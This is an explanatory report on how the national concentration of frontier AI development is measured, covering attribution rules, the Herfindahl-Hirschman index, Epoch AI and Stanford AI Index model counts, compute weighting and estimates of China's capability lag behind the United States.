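# Measuring how concentrated frontier AI development is across countries

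## What is counted, and how concentration is expressed

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, or with the largest amounts of computation. It is concentrated to the extent that a few countries account for most of the models, or for most of the people, chips and money behind them. Research groups, think tanks, universities and investment-data companies publish figures on this concentration. Their figures for a country's share often vary, and much of the variation comes from differences in counting rules.

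The term "frontier model" has no fixed definition. Epoch AI, a research group whose databases underlie much of the public evidence, defines frontier models in its guide to the database fields as those in the top five by computation when they were released, but its overview of the same database uses the top ten. "Notable model" is a looser label for models that Epoch AI has marked as, for example, state of the art, highly cited or historically significant.

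### From researchers to a finished model

To build a frontier model, researchers design a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and choose the data it will learn from. In the training run, engineers feed this data through thousands of specialised chips, networked to work as one machine. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

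Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train Llama 2-70B, for example, which Meta released in July 2023, in two ways. The first uses a rule of thumb of six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second uses the hardware. Meta used about 1.72 million chip-hours on chips that can perform about 312 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumes that 40 per cent of this capacity did useful work, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, within a tenth of the first estimate. On 1,000 chips, this training would take about ten weeks. Training runs have since grown, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes leading models that trained for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens.

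OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Outsiders can collect data on researchers, chips, money and training runs. Researchers put their names and employers on their papers. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), from the American think tank MacroPolo, calls talent one of the most directly quantifiable parts of an AI ecosystem, because leading research is relatively open. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes chips as "the most important physical input" to AI systems. A handful of companies design them and report their revenue, customs officers record them at borders, and the data centres that house them have addresses. Start-ups and investors announce many of their deals. A training run produces a model with a name, a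 date and a developer.

Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. As a result, the figures for the models that matter most for measuring concentration are increasingly estimates.

### Which country gets the credit

Suppose a company has its headquarters in country A, its research laboratory in country B, its rented chips in country C, and its investors in country D. If it trains a frontier model, which country should the model be counted under?

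A count of models would most likely assign the model to A. Our World in Data, a British publisher of statistics, reuses Epoch AI's data in *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) and assigns each system to the country where its authors' primary organisation is located. Epoch AI records the country or countries associated with the developer, and has a separate label, "Multinational", for organisations associated with several. Stanford HAI counts a model for every country in which at least one author's institution is based. Under that rule, the model could count for A, B or both, depending on whether one treats the company or its laboratory as the institution.

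The researchers are harder to assign to a country. MacroPolo's 2019 rule places them in A, although they live and work in B. For example, MacroPolo counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as affiliated with an American institution. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) sorts researchers by their employer's headquarters in one chart and by their own location in the next. For researchers' country of origin, MacroPolo uses the country of their first degree, which may be none of the four.

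Different counting methods can assign the same chips to different countries. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters (large sets of networked AI chips) lists each cluster under the country where it is physically located, C, and records the owner and users in separate fields. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits the chips to the cloud company that rents them out, which may have its headquarters in a fifth country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a count by use, which credits them to the developer, in A. Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains, and this method again assigns them to C. Investment trackers must choose between A, where the company receives the money, and D, where the money comes from.

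These rules suit different questions. A government that wants to know whether it could switch off a supercomputer should look at location, and one that wants to know whose executives decide what to train should look at headquarters. Readers go wrong when they take an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that the location of a supercomputer does not settle who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud.

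Models built jointly by two countries can also be counted twice, as Stanford HAI acknowledges of its own rule. Suppose that, of ten models produced worldwide in a year, country A builds five alone, country B builds three alone, and the two build two together. Counting the joint models for both countries gives A seven models and B five, or 70 and 50 per cent of the ten, which add up to 120 per cent. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, instead allocates multinational models among the countries involved. With an even split, A has six models and B four, and the shares add up to 100 per cent.

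### Two-country share, HHI and effective countries

The simplest summary of the countries' shares is the two-country share. This is the American share plus the Chinese share in real data, and the sum of the two largest shares in the invented worlds below.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses all the shares. It squares each one and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the share of country 1, written as a fraction, and n is the number of countries. Squaring gives large shares much more weight. A share of 0.6 adds 0.36 to the index, while a share of 0.1 adds only 0.01. The index is near 0 when many countries have small, similar shares, and 1 when a single country has everything. If you pick one of the world's chips at random, put it back and pick again, the HHI is the probability that both picks come from the same country.

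Economists devised the index for firms in a market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Albert Hirschman introduced it in 1945 and Orris Herfindahl did so later, so it carries both names. American competition officials write the shares as percentages, which makes their scale end at 10,000, because they found squaring fractions annoying, according to a story that ProMarket (2024) repeats. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a market, which score 2,600, or 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1. The department generally treats a market above 1,800 (0.18) as highly concentrated. That threshold is for judging mergers between firms, and there is no good reason to apply it to countries, which nobody expects to be of similar size.

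Most people will find the reciprocal of the HHI, 1/HHI, easier to picture than the index itself. If n countries have equal shares, each adds 1/n² to the index, so the HHI is 1/n and its reciprocal is n. The reciprocal is therefore the number of equal-sized countries that would produce the same index, or the "effective number of countries". An HHI of 0.31, for example, corresponds to about 3.2 equal-sized countries. Akimitsu credits this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman, who proposed it for firms in 1969.

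Now take three invented worlds with five countries each.

| | Shares (%) | Two-country share | HHI | Effective countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| World 2 | 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 70% | 0.275 | 3.6 |
| World 3 | 40, 40, 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 80% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

In world 1, one country has a 60% share and four have 10% each, so the sum of squared shares is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. In world 2, two countries have 35% each and three have 10% each, so the sum is 2 × 0.1225 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.275. The top two countries hold 70% in both worlds, so the two-country share shows that development is concentrated in two countries but not whether one of them dominates.

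The HHI depends on the gap between the two leading countries as well as on their combined share. If T is the two-country share and G is the gap, the two leaders together contribute (T² + G²)/2 to the HHI. T is the same in worlds 1 and 2, so T²/2 is 0.245 in both. The gap is 0.5 in world 1, which adds 0.125, and zero in world 2. The HHI can therefore fall while the two-country share rises, if the runner-up catches up fast enough, as happens in a move from world 1 to world 3. Without any error in calculation, someone using only the HHI would then report that concentration had eased, while someone using only the two-country share would report that it had grown.

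The HHI also has limitations. It doesn't change if the two leaders swap places, and it doesn't necessarily fall as the number of participants grows. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which studies commercial ties between companies, finds concentration rising even as the number of companies grows, because activity at the largest ones seems to increase faster.

Many sources name a few countries and group the others as "rest of world". Akimitsu includes this remainder in the total but does not square it, which gives a lower bound on concentration. If a source for world 1 named only the leader and one other country, this method would give 0.37, compared with a true value of 0.40. Treating the remainder as a single country would give 0.46.

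Dropping the remainder altogether is worse. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) rescales the shares of 12 countries and regions to add up to 100 per cent. This is a legitimate way to follow those 12 over time, but the index can never fall below 833, or 0.083, and its level cannot be compared with that of an index for the whole world. The distortion can be large. Keeping only the two leaders of world 2 and one of its smaller countries, and rescaling their shares, raises the HHI from 0.275 to 0.40, the same as in world 1.

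### Stocks, flows and the year 2022

A stock is what exists on a given day, such as all the AI chips installed in a country. A flow is what arrives over a period, such as the chips its companies buy in a year. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch AI adds them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

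A country's share of all installed chips (the stock) can differ greatly from its share of the chips added over a year (the flow). Suppose country A has 80 of the world's 100 chips in January and buys 80 of the 200 added by December. Its share of the flow is 40 per cent, while its share of the stock is 160 out of 300, or 53 per cent. If the world had added only 20 chips and A had again bought 40 per cent of them, A would still hold 73 per cent of the stock. The faster the total grows, the faster a country's share of the stock moves towards its share of the flow.

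AI chips are close to the fast case. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace, an early leader's share of the stock falls quickly unless it keeps buying. The stock in use is also smaller than cumulative sales, because chips take time to install. The same analysis puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

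The distinction between stocks and flows also applies to the other counts. The number of models released in a year is a flow, and so is a year's venture capital. Our World in Data publishes a cumulative count of large models, which is a stock, so a country's total still includes models that everyone has stopped using.

For all these measures, 2022 is a sensible baseline because its figures mostly predate both US export controls on advanced AI chips and the release of ChatGPT. The US government imposed the first of these controls in October 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Chinese buyers could legally purchase Nvidia's A100 until then, so later national chip figures reflect American policy as well as demand. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and investment in computing rose sharply. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity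 grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because the two events came within two months of each other, a 2022 baseline cannot separate their effects.

The 2022 baseline is also incomplete. Epoch AI's sales estimates for that year cover only Nvidia; those for Google start in 2023 and those for other chip designers in 2024. The figures for 2022 can change, too, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its model database. Stanford HAI, which used a snapshot of the database taken on 12 February 2026, warns that its yearly totals may therefore differ from those in the previous edition. Comparing 2022 with a later year is safe only if both numbers come from the same snapshot.

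## Counting notable models by country: Epoch AI's database and the Stanford AI Index

The best-known national figures on AI development come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which each year counts the notable models in Epoch AI's database by country. The latest count, in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), is 50 for the United States and 30 for China in 2025.

### How a model becomes notable

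Epoch AI marks about 30 per cent of the models in its database as notable, or 1,128 out of 3,731 according to Epoch AI's *Records*. A model qualifies if it meets any one of the following conditions, which come from Epoch AI's *Inclusion*:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
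- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best existing model for a task of genuine interest, which its developers usually show with a benchmark (a standard test).
- It has a comparable level of historical significance.

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their own discretion, for example because it performs an important task unusually cheaply.

Several of these conditions require judgement. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. It also accepts other evidence. For example, the weather model GraphCast qualifies because its developers compared it with other models on a weather database that is not a benchmark.

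The cost condition gets stricter as training gets more expensive. *70 Years of AI*, Malik's independent analysis of Epoch AI's data, gives a peak training cost of $388 million. One per cent of that is almost $3.9 million, so a model that cost $2 million would no longer qualify on cost alone.

The citation condition is unclear. Epoch AI's overview of the database still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which lists revisions to the documentation from June 2024 to July 2025, does not mention a change. Anyone comparing an old count with a recent one may be using two definitions of "highly cited".

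The more serious problem for national shares is that the conditions have worked better for some countries than for others. When Epoch AI used a January 2025 snapshot to study the growth of computation in Chinese models, it dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it. A rise in China's count could therefore mean either that Chinese developers are building more notable models or that Epoch AI is getting better at finding them.

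### The count for 2025

In the 12 February 2026 snapshot, South Korea ranks third for 2025 with five models. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong have one each. Joint models count once for every country involved.

The snapshot contains 95 notable models for 2025. The United States accounts for about 53 per cent of them, China for 32 per cent and South Korea for 5 per cent. The United States and China together account for 84 per cent. Summing the squared shares of the places listed gives an HHI of about 0.38, the same as for 2.6 equal-sized countries. The shares and the HHI are slightly too high if the 95 include joint models.

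A few companies account for most of the national totals. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, which together is about half of the world total. LG AI Research released four, which may be four of South Korea's five. OpenAI's 19 models are 38 per cent of the American count. If OpenAI had put the same research into ten releases, the American total would have been 41 instead of 50, though American AI would have been no weaker. Epoch AI limits this effect by preferring the version of a model that used the most compute, but it includes other versions if they are notable themselves.

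Companies developed 87 of the 95 models, or 91.6 per cent. Universities developed one on their own and five together with companies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put industry's share at nearly 90 per cent for 2024, up from 60 per cent for 2023. Many more countries have good universities than have companies that can pay for large training runs, so the shift towards industry alone would tend to concentrate the count in fewer countries.

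### Why the editions cannot be compared

The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 40 and 15 for 2024, and the 2026 edition reported 50 and 30 for 2025. Comparing the last two editions suggests that China's count doubled in a year and America's rose by a quarter, and some press reports drew that conclusion.

They were wrong, or at least had no basis for the claim. The 2026 edition reports that releases fell in every major area in 2025. Its snapshot must therefore contain at least 51 American and 31 Chinese models for 2024, compared with 40 and 15 in the 2025 edition.

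| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Web page of the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US 61, China 15 | | | |
| 2024 | | US 40, China 15 | US at least 51, China at least 31 | |
| 2025 | | | US 50, China 30 | US 59, China 35 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, China's count for 2024 more than doubled and America's grew by more than a quarter. Both editions came out after 2024 had ended, but the database changed between them. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff add older models and also refresh citation counts every month, so a paper can pass the citation threshold years after publication. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

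The revisions also raised China's count for 2024 proportionally much more than America's, which fits Epoch AI's remark that it used to mark fewer Chinese models as notable. The 2025 edition listed 2.7 American models for each Chinese one in 2024. The ratio for 2025 in the later snapshot is 1.7, but much of the apparent narrowing comes from models missing from the earlier snapshot.

The later snapshot allows a comparison between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's breakdown of models by type of access gives world totals of 91 notable models for 2022, 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Stanford HAI warns that these totals may not match its other charts exactly, though they do for 2025. At least 82 of the 98 models from 2024 (84 per cent) were American or Chinese, leaving joint models aside. The figure for 2025 is 80 out of 95 (also 84 per cent). The two countries' combined share therefore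 cannot have risen noticeably in 2025, and it may have fallen.

Even the fall in releases is provisional. The web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) now gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025. It doesn't give a snapshot date, but the figures probably changed because Epoch AI has added models since February. Both new figures are above the minimum for 2024, so at least part of the decline may have been due to a delay in recording recent models. The ratio of American to Chinese models changed less than the counts, rising only from 1.67 to 1.69.

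The same delay makes any total for 2026 premature. Epoch AI will keep adding 2026 models well into 2027, and will add the less famous ones last.

The Index's original count for 2022 is of little use as a baseline because the label, the attribution rule and the database have all changed since. The 2023 edition counted "significant machine learning systems", the forerunner of notable models, and assigned researchers to the country where their institution had its headquarters. It gave 16 American, eight British and three Chinese systems. The February 2026 snapshot has 91 models for 2022, more than three times the original total for those three countries. Comparing the original American and Chinese counts of 16 to 3 with 50 to 30 would repeat the mistake of the press reports on a larger scale.

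### Counting every large model

Epoch AI also counts every model, notable or not, that is known or estimated to have used more than 10²³ FLOP in training, about an eighth of what Llama 2-70B used. This threshold is the same for every year. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) equates it to a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. To find these models, Epoch AI's researchers searched benchmark results, model repositories and company announcements. They also searched non-English media and leaderboards, with particular attention to Chinese sources, which should make this count less biased than the count of notable models. They may still have missed models that developers kept secret.

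Epoch AI publishes the running totals behind its chart of these models, up to early September 2025. The totals are stacked, so a country's cumulative count is the gap between its line and the line below. Subtracting each year-end gap from the next gives yearly counts that all come from a single snapshot of the data. The published lines are slightly smoothed, so a yearly count may be off by about one.

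| Year of release | United States | China | Multinational | United Kingdom | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 (35%) | 2 (5%) | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) | 4 (14%) | 31 |
| 2023 | 38 (32%) | 45 (38%) | 12 (10%) | 1 (1%) | 23 (19%) | 119 |
| 2024 | 59 (35%) | 58 (35%) | 25 (15%) | 3 (2%) | 21 (13%) | 166 |
| 2025, to early September | 42 (34%) | 62 (50%) | 11 (9%) | 0 (0%) | 9 (7%) | 124 |

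The American share stayed at about a third throughout, while China's rose from 5 per cent to half. All other single countries, including the United Kingdom, together had about a fifth in 2022 and 2023 and 7 per cent by 2025.

The "multinational" column holds models whose developers come from different countries. In 2022 it is large enough to make the combined share of the United States and China uncertain. Leaving out all the multinational models gives the two countries 41 per cent for 2022 and 84 per cent for 2025. Crediting them with all of these models gives 80 and 93 per cent. The highest possible figure for 2022 is still below the lowest possible figure for 2025, so on this count the two-country share grew, however the joint models are divided. The margin is small, though, and with only 31 models in 2022, a few late additions from China or other countries would shift it.

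This result covers large models in general, most of which are nowhere near the frontier. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 4,000 times the threshold. It counts as one model, as does a small language model that barely passes the threshold. The threshold also gets easier to reach every year as chips improve. China's lead in 2025 means that Chinese developers released more models that cost at least several hundred thousand dollars to train, not that they released the best ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

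The figures in the text above Epoch AI's chart differ from the chart's data. In the text, the American share is over half, the Chinese share is a quarter, and the United Kingdom has 42 models. In the data, the United States has 151 of 453 models (33 per cent), China has 169 (37 per cent) and the United Kingdom has nine. The text seems to describe an older version of the chart. New Chinese models can explain the fall in America's share, but new models elsewhere cannot reduce the cumulative British count from 42 to nine. Most likely, Epoch AI used to count joint models for each country involved and now lists them as "multinational".

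Our World in Data still counts a model from several countries in each country's total, according to its processing notes, although it describes its figures as the location of the authors' primary organisation. The United Kingdom's total can therefore differ by dozens between two charts of the same models.

### Where Google DeepMind belongs

Many of the British models in question probably come from a single laboratory, DeepMind, which began in the United Kingdom in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another Google research division, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. According to Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*, the company is headquartered in London and has research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Its owner, Alphabet, is based in California, as was much of Google Brain.

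Epoch AI's table of model capabilities lists both the United Kingdom and the United States as the country of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, two Google DeepMind models from late 2025. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research as Google's when it ranks organisations. It lists 12 notable Google models for 2025 but only one British model, so it must have credited most or all of Google's models to the United States alone. This seems to conflict with its own rule, under which a laboratory with authors in London should also count for the United Kingdom.

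The choice matters a great deal for the result. Suppose that Google DeepMind developed all 12 of Google's models, and that the one British model came from someone else. The 2025 count would then look like this under different rules:

| Treatment of Google's 12 models | United States | United Kingdom | Two-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited to the United States | 50 | 1 | 84% |
| Credited to both countries | 50 | 13 | 84% |
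| Split equally | 44 | 7 | 78% |
| Credited to the headquarters in London | 38 | 13 | 72% |

Under the second and fourth rules, the United Kingdom is third, far ahead of South Korea, and it stays ahead under an equal split. The American lead over China ranges from eight to 20 models depending on the rule. The two countries' combined share varies by 13 percentage points, far more than it could have risen between 2024 and 2025.

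As with other attribution rules, the right way to count a model developed in several countries depends on the question. Splitting credit equally among the countries is a reasonable compromise when nobody outside the company knows how many of the model's developers worked in each.

The merger also makes counts harder to compare over time. Before April 2023, a Google Brain model counted as American and a DeepMind model as British or joint, depending on the rule. Afterwards, the same researchers worked for one organisation associated with two countries. A strict headquarters rule would have shifted Google Brain's output from the United States to the United Kingdom without the researchers moving. Epoch AI reduces this problem by keeping Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations, so the older Google Brain models can still count as American.

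A company that moves its headquarters raises a similar difficulty. *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of large models, takes each model's country from the entry for the organisation. If Epoch AI changed the country in that entry after a move, the table would presumably assign all of the company's earlier models to the new country. To avoid this, Epoch AI would have to list the company as two organisations, as it does with Google's laboratories.

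Hong Kong is a similar but smaller case. Stanford HAI lists it separately from China, so including it would raise the Chinese count for 2025 from 30 to 31, unless the model is a joint one already counted for China. The organisations in that year's ranking include the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen research institute, which is in mainland China.

People who reuse the data add their own rules. Malik found that the United States accounts for two-thirds of all frontier models in the database, the United Kingdom for 7 per cent and China for 4 per cent. When a model had several countries, Malik kept only a primary one. Epoch AI's table of capabilities lists the United Kingdom before the United States for Google DeepMind. If Malik's method picked the first country listed, the British 7 per cent includes some models that Stanford HAI would call American. The figures also cover the database's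 whole history, so they understate China's share in recent years.

### Weighting models by compute

Counting every model equally is a poor way to measure frontier development, where a few very large training runs matter most. The obvious remedy is to add up training compute and calculate each country's share, which can give a very different result. If country A releases ten models of 10²⁴ FLOP each and country B releases one model trained with as much compute as Grok-3, country A has 91 per cent of the models but 2 per cent of the compute.

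Poleg applies this method to Epoch AI's notable models year by year, splitting joint models equally. In the version that runs to 7 August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute. They also have most of the notable models, so both measures show concentration in the same two countries. The compute estimates also suggest that models from elsewhere are mostly small.

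Weighting models by compute should favour the United States over China. Stanford HAI finds that American models still use more compute than Chinese ones, but adds that nobody can fully confirm this for recent years because American developers have not reported their training compute.

When developers don't disclose a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. For Grok-3, Epoch AI used the reported training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and a statement by xAI about an earlier model. If developers disclose neither the hardware nor the size of the model and its training data, outsiders can use the model's performance as a last resort. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch AI also used benchmark scores to find models above 10²⁵ FLOP from lesser-known developers, looking for scores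 at least as high as the lowest among models known to have passed that threshold.

This last method overestimates the compute of a developer that reaches a high score with unusually little, because it assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its competitors. If American export controls have forced Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, as is plausible, estimates from benchmark scores would overstate China's share of compute. The compute-weighted share would then partly measure capability, which it was supposed to help explain.

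Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by reliability. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of three of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of ten and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. These errors can greatly change national shares. For example, if American models are estimated at 80 units of compute and Chinese models at 20, the estimated American share is 80 per cent. If the Chinese figure is exact but the American one is three times too high, the true American share is 57 per cent. If the American figure is three times too low, the share is 92 per cent. With a factor of ten, the range is 29 to 98 per cent. Errors in individual estimates partly cancel out when there are many models of similar size, but here a few giant models make up most of the total. Developers' secrecy may also bias many of the estimates in the same direction.

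Missing estimates distort the results more than imprecise ones. Only 38 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's database have a figure for training compute, and Poleg's method leaves out the rest, in effect counting their compute as zero. This matters because the missing models are not all small. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese capabilities gives no compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was at the frontier when it came out in December 2025.

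The data may also be missing compute from Google DeepMind. If Epoch AI assigns the laboratory to both the United States and the United Kingdom in the file that Poleg uses, half of its compute should appear outside the United States and China. Google DeepMind trains some of the largest models in the world, so the rest of the world should have a visible share. That share has almost disappeared, which suggests that many of the laboratory's recent models have no compute estimate.

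## How far behind the leading models each country is

The number of notable models a country produces, such as China's 30 in 2025, doesn't show how close they are to the frontier, so researchers also compare how well the models perform. They express the distance between countries as a gap in ratings from users' votes, a gap on an index that combines many benchmarks, or the number of months by which a country's best model trails the leader.

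Epoch AI describes the United States and China as "far ahead of everyone else", and most measures put the United States first. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about two to eight months.

### The 2.7 per cent lead

Stanford HAI reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Lynch (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary for general readers, that China appears to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead".

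The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings that work like Elo ratings in chess. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The gap of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's rating.

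This percentage is meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, but it would shrink the American lead to 1.6 per cent.

The Elo formula converts the gap into something meaningful, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

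Here D is the difference in points. For D = 39, the power of ten is about 0.80, so P is 1/1.80, or 56 per cent. Arena's users would prefer the American model's answer in 56 per cent of comparisons and the Chinese model's in 44 per cent, with a tie counting as half a win for each.

The lead in votes is therefore small, as Stanford HAI's percentage suggests, but the models may still differ a lot in capability. Both can answer many everyday requests well, so votes on those depend mostly on taste. If one model won every vote on the hardest 11 per cent of requests and the two split the rest evenly, the better model would again win about 56 per cent overall, even though the other could be useless for the hardest work.

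According to Stanford HAI, the United States had a substantial lead on Arena in 2023. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was only five points behind OpenAI's o1, a gap that corresponds to a 51 per cent win rate for o1. Stanford HAI also says that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, but Claude Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model in June.

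### What the indices add

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, which can include tests too hard or laborious for website visitors to judge. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so percentages of an ECI score are meaningless, as they are for Arena ratings. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American.

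The top American scores have kept rising since. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 169 points each (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival, the Intelligence Index, which averages about ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports 60 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 54 for the two best Chinese models. Willison, a software developer who tried Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at its launch in October, reports 58 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi, and 53 each for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks between versions of the index, which is how OpenAI's score could fall from 60 to 53 without its models getting worse.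 Neither the scores nor the gaps are therefore safe to compare over time.

The October scores put a Chinese company ahead of OpenAI and Google, but the ranking depends on the index. The ECI scores GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Opus 5.5, while the Intelligence Index puts GPT-6 Astra five points behind, with the Chinese model Kimi between them.

An average can also hide a large gap on one kind of task, as the newsletter Interconnects warns. Kimi K3, for example, came third on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot launched it in July 2026, according to Interconnects. That month, British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US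 rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

### Months behind

Measuring the lag in months avoids the problem of arbitrary scales, since it requires only a ranking and release dates. For each day, Epoch AI takes the Chinese model with the highest ECI score and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. By this method, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with daily values ranging from four to 14 months.

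The longest lag dates from the start of the period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. China was therefore more than nine months behind at the end of 2023, and the lag grew to 14 months.

China's lag was still long at the end of 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on the Intelligence Index, matches DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months older. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind, the time since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. China's lag thus fell by several months within a few weeks because DeepSeek quickly copied a new approach, in which models reason at length before answering.

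Small revisions to the scores can change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch AI's comparison, which ends in December 2025, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so China was about eight months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 2.2 points below o3. In a later Epoch AI table with re-estimated scores, the gap is 0.8 points. Under the one-point rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 would then count as having caught up with o3, and the lag for December 2025 could be as short as four months.

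Most estimates of the lag for 2026 compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. This comparison is relevant to the gap between China and the United States because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart explain that this is between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

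Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores models from different periods on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

NDTV reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of the lag on cyber tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

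| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testers, reported by Axios | DeepSeek's newest | Government evaluation | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | April 2026 | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
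| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
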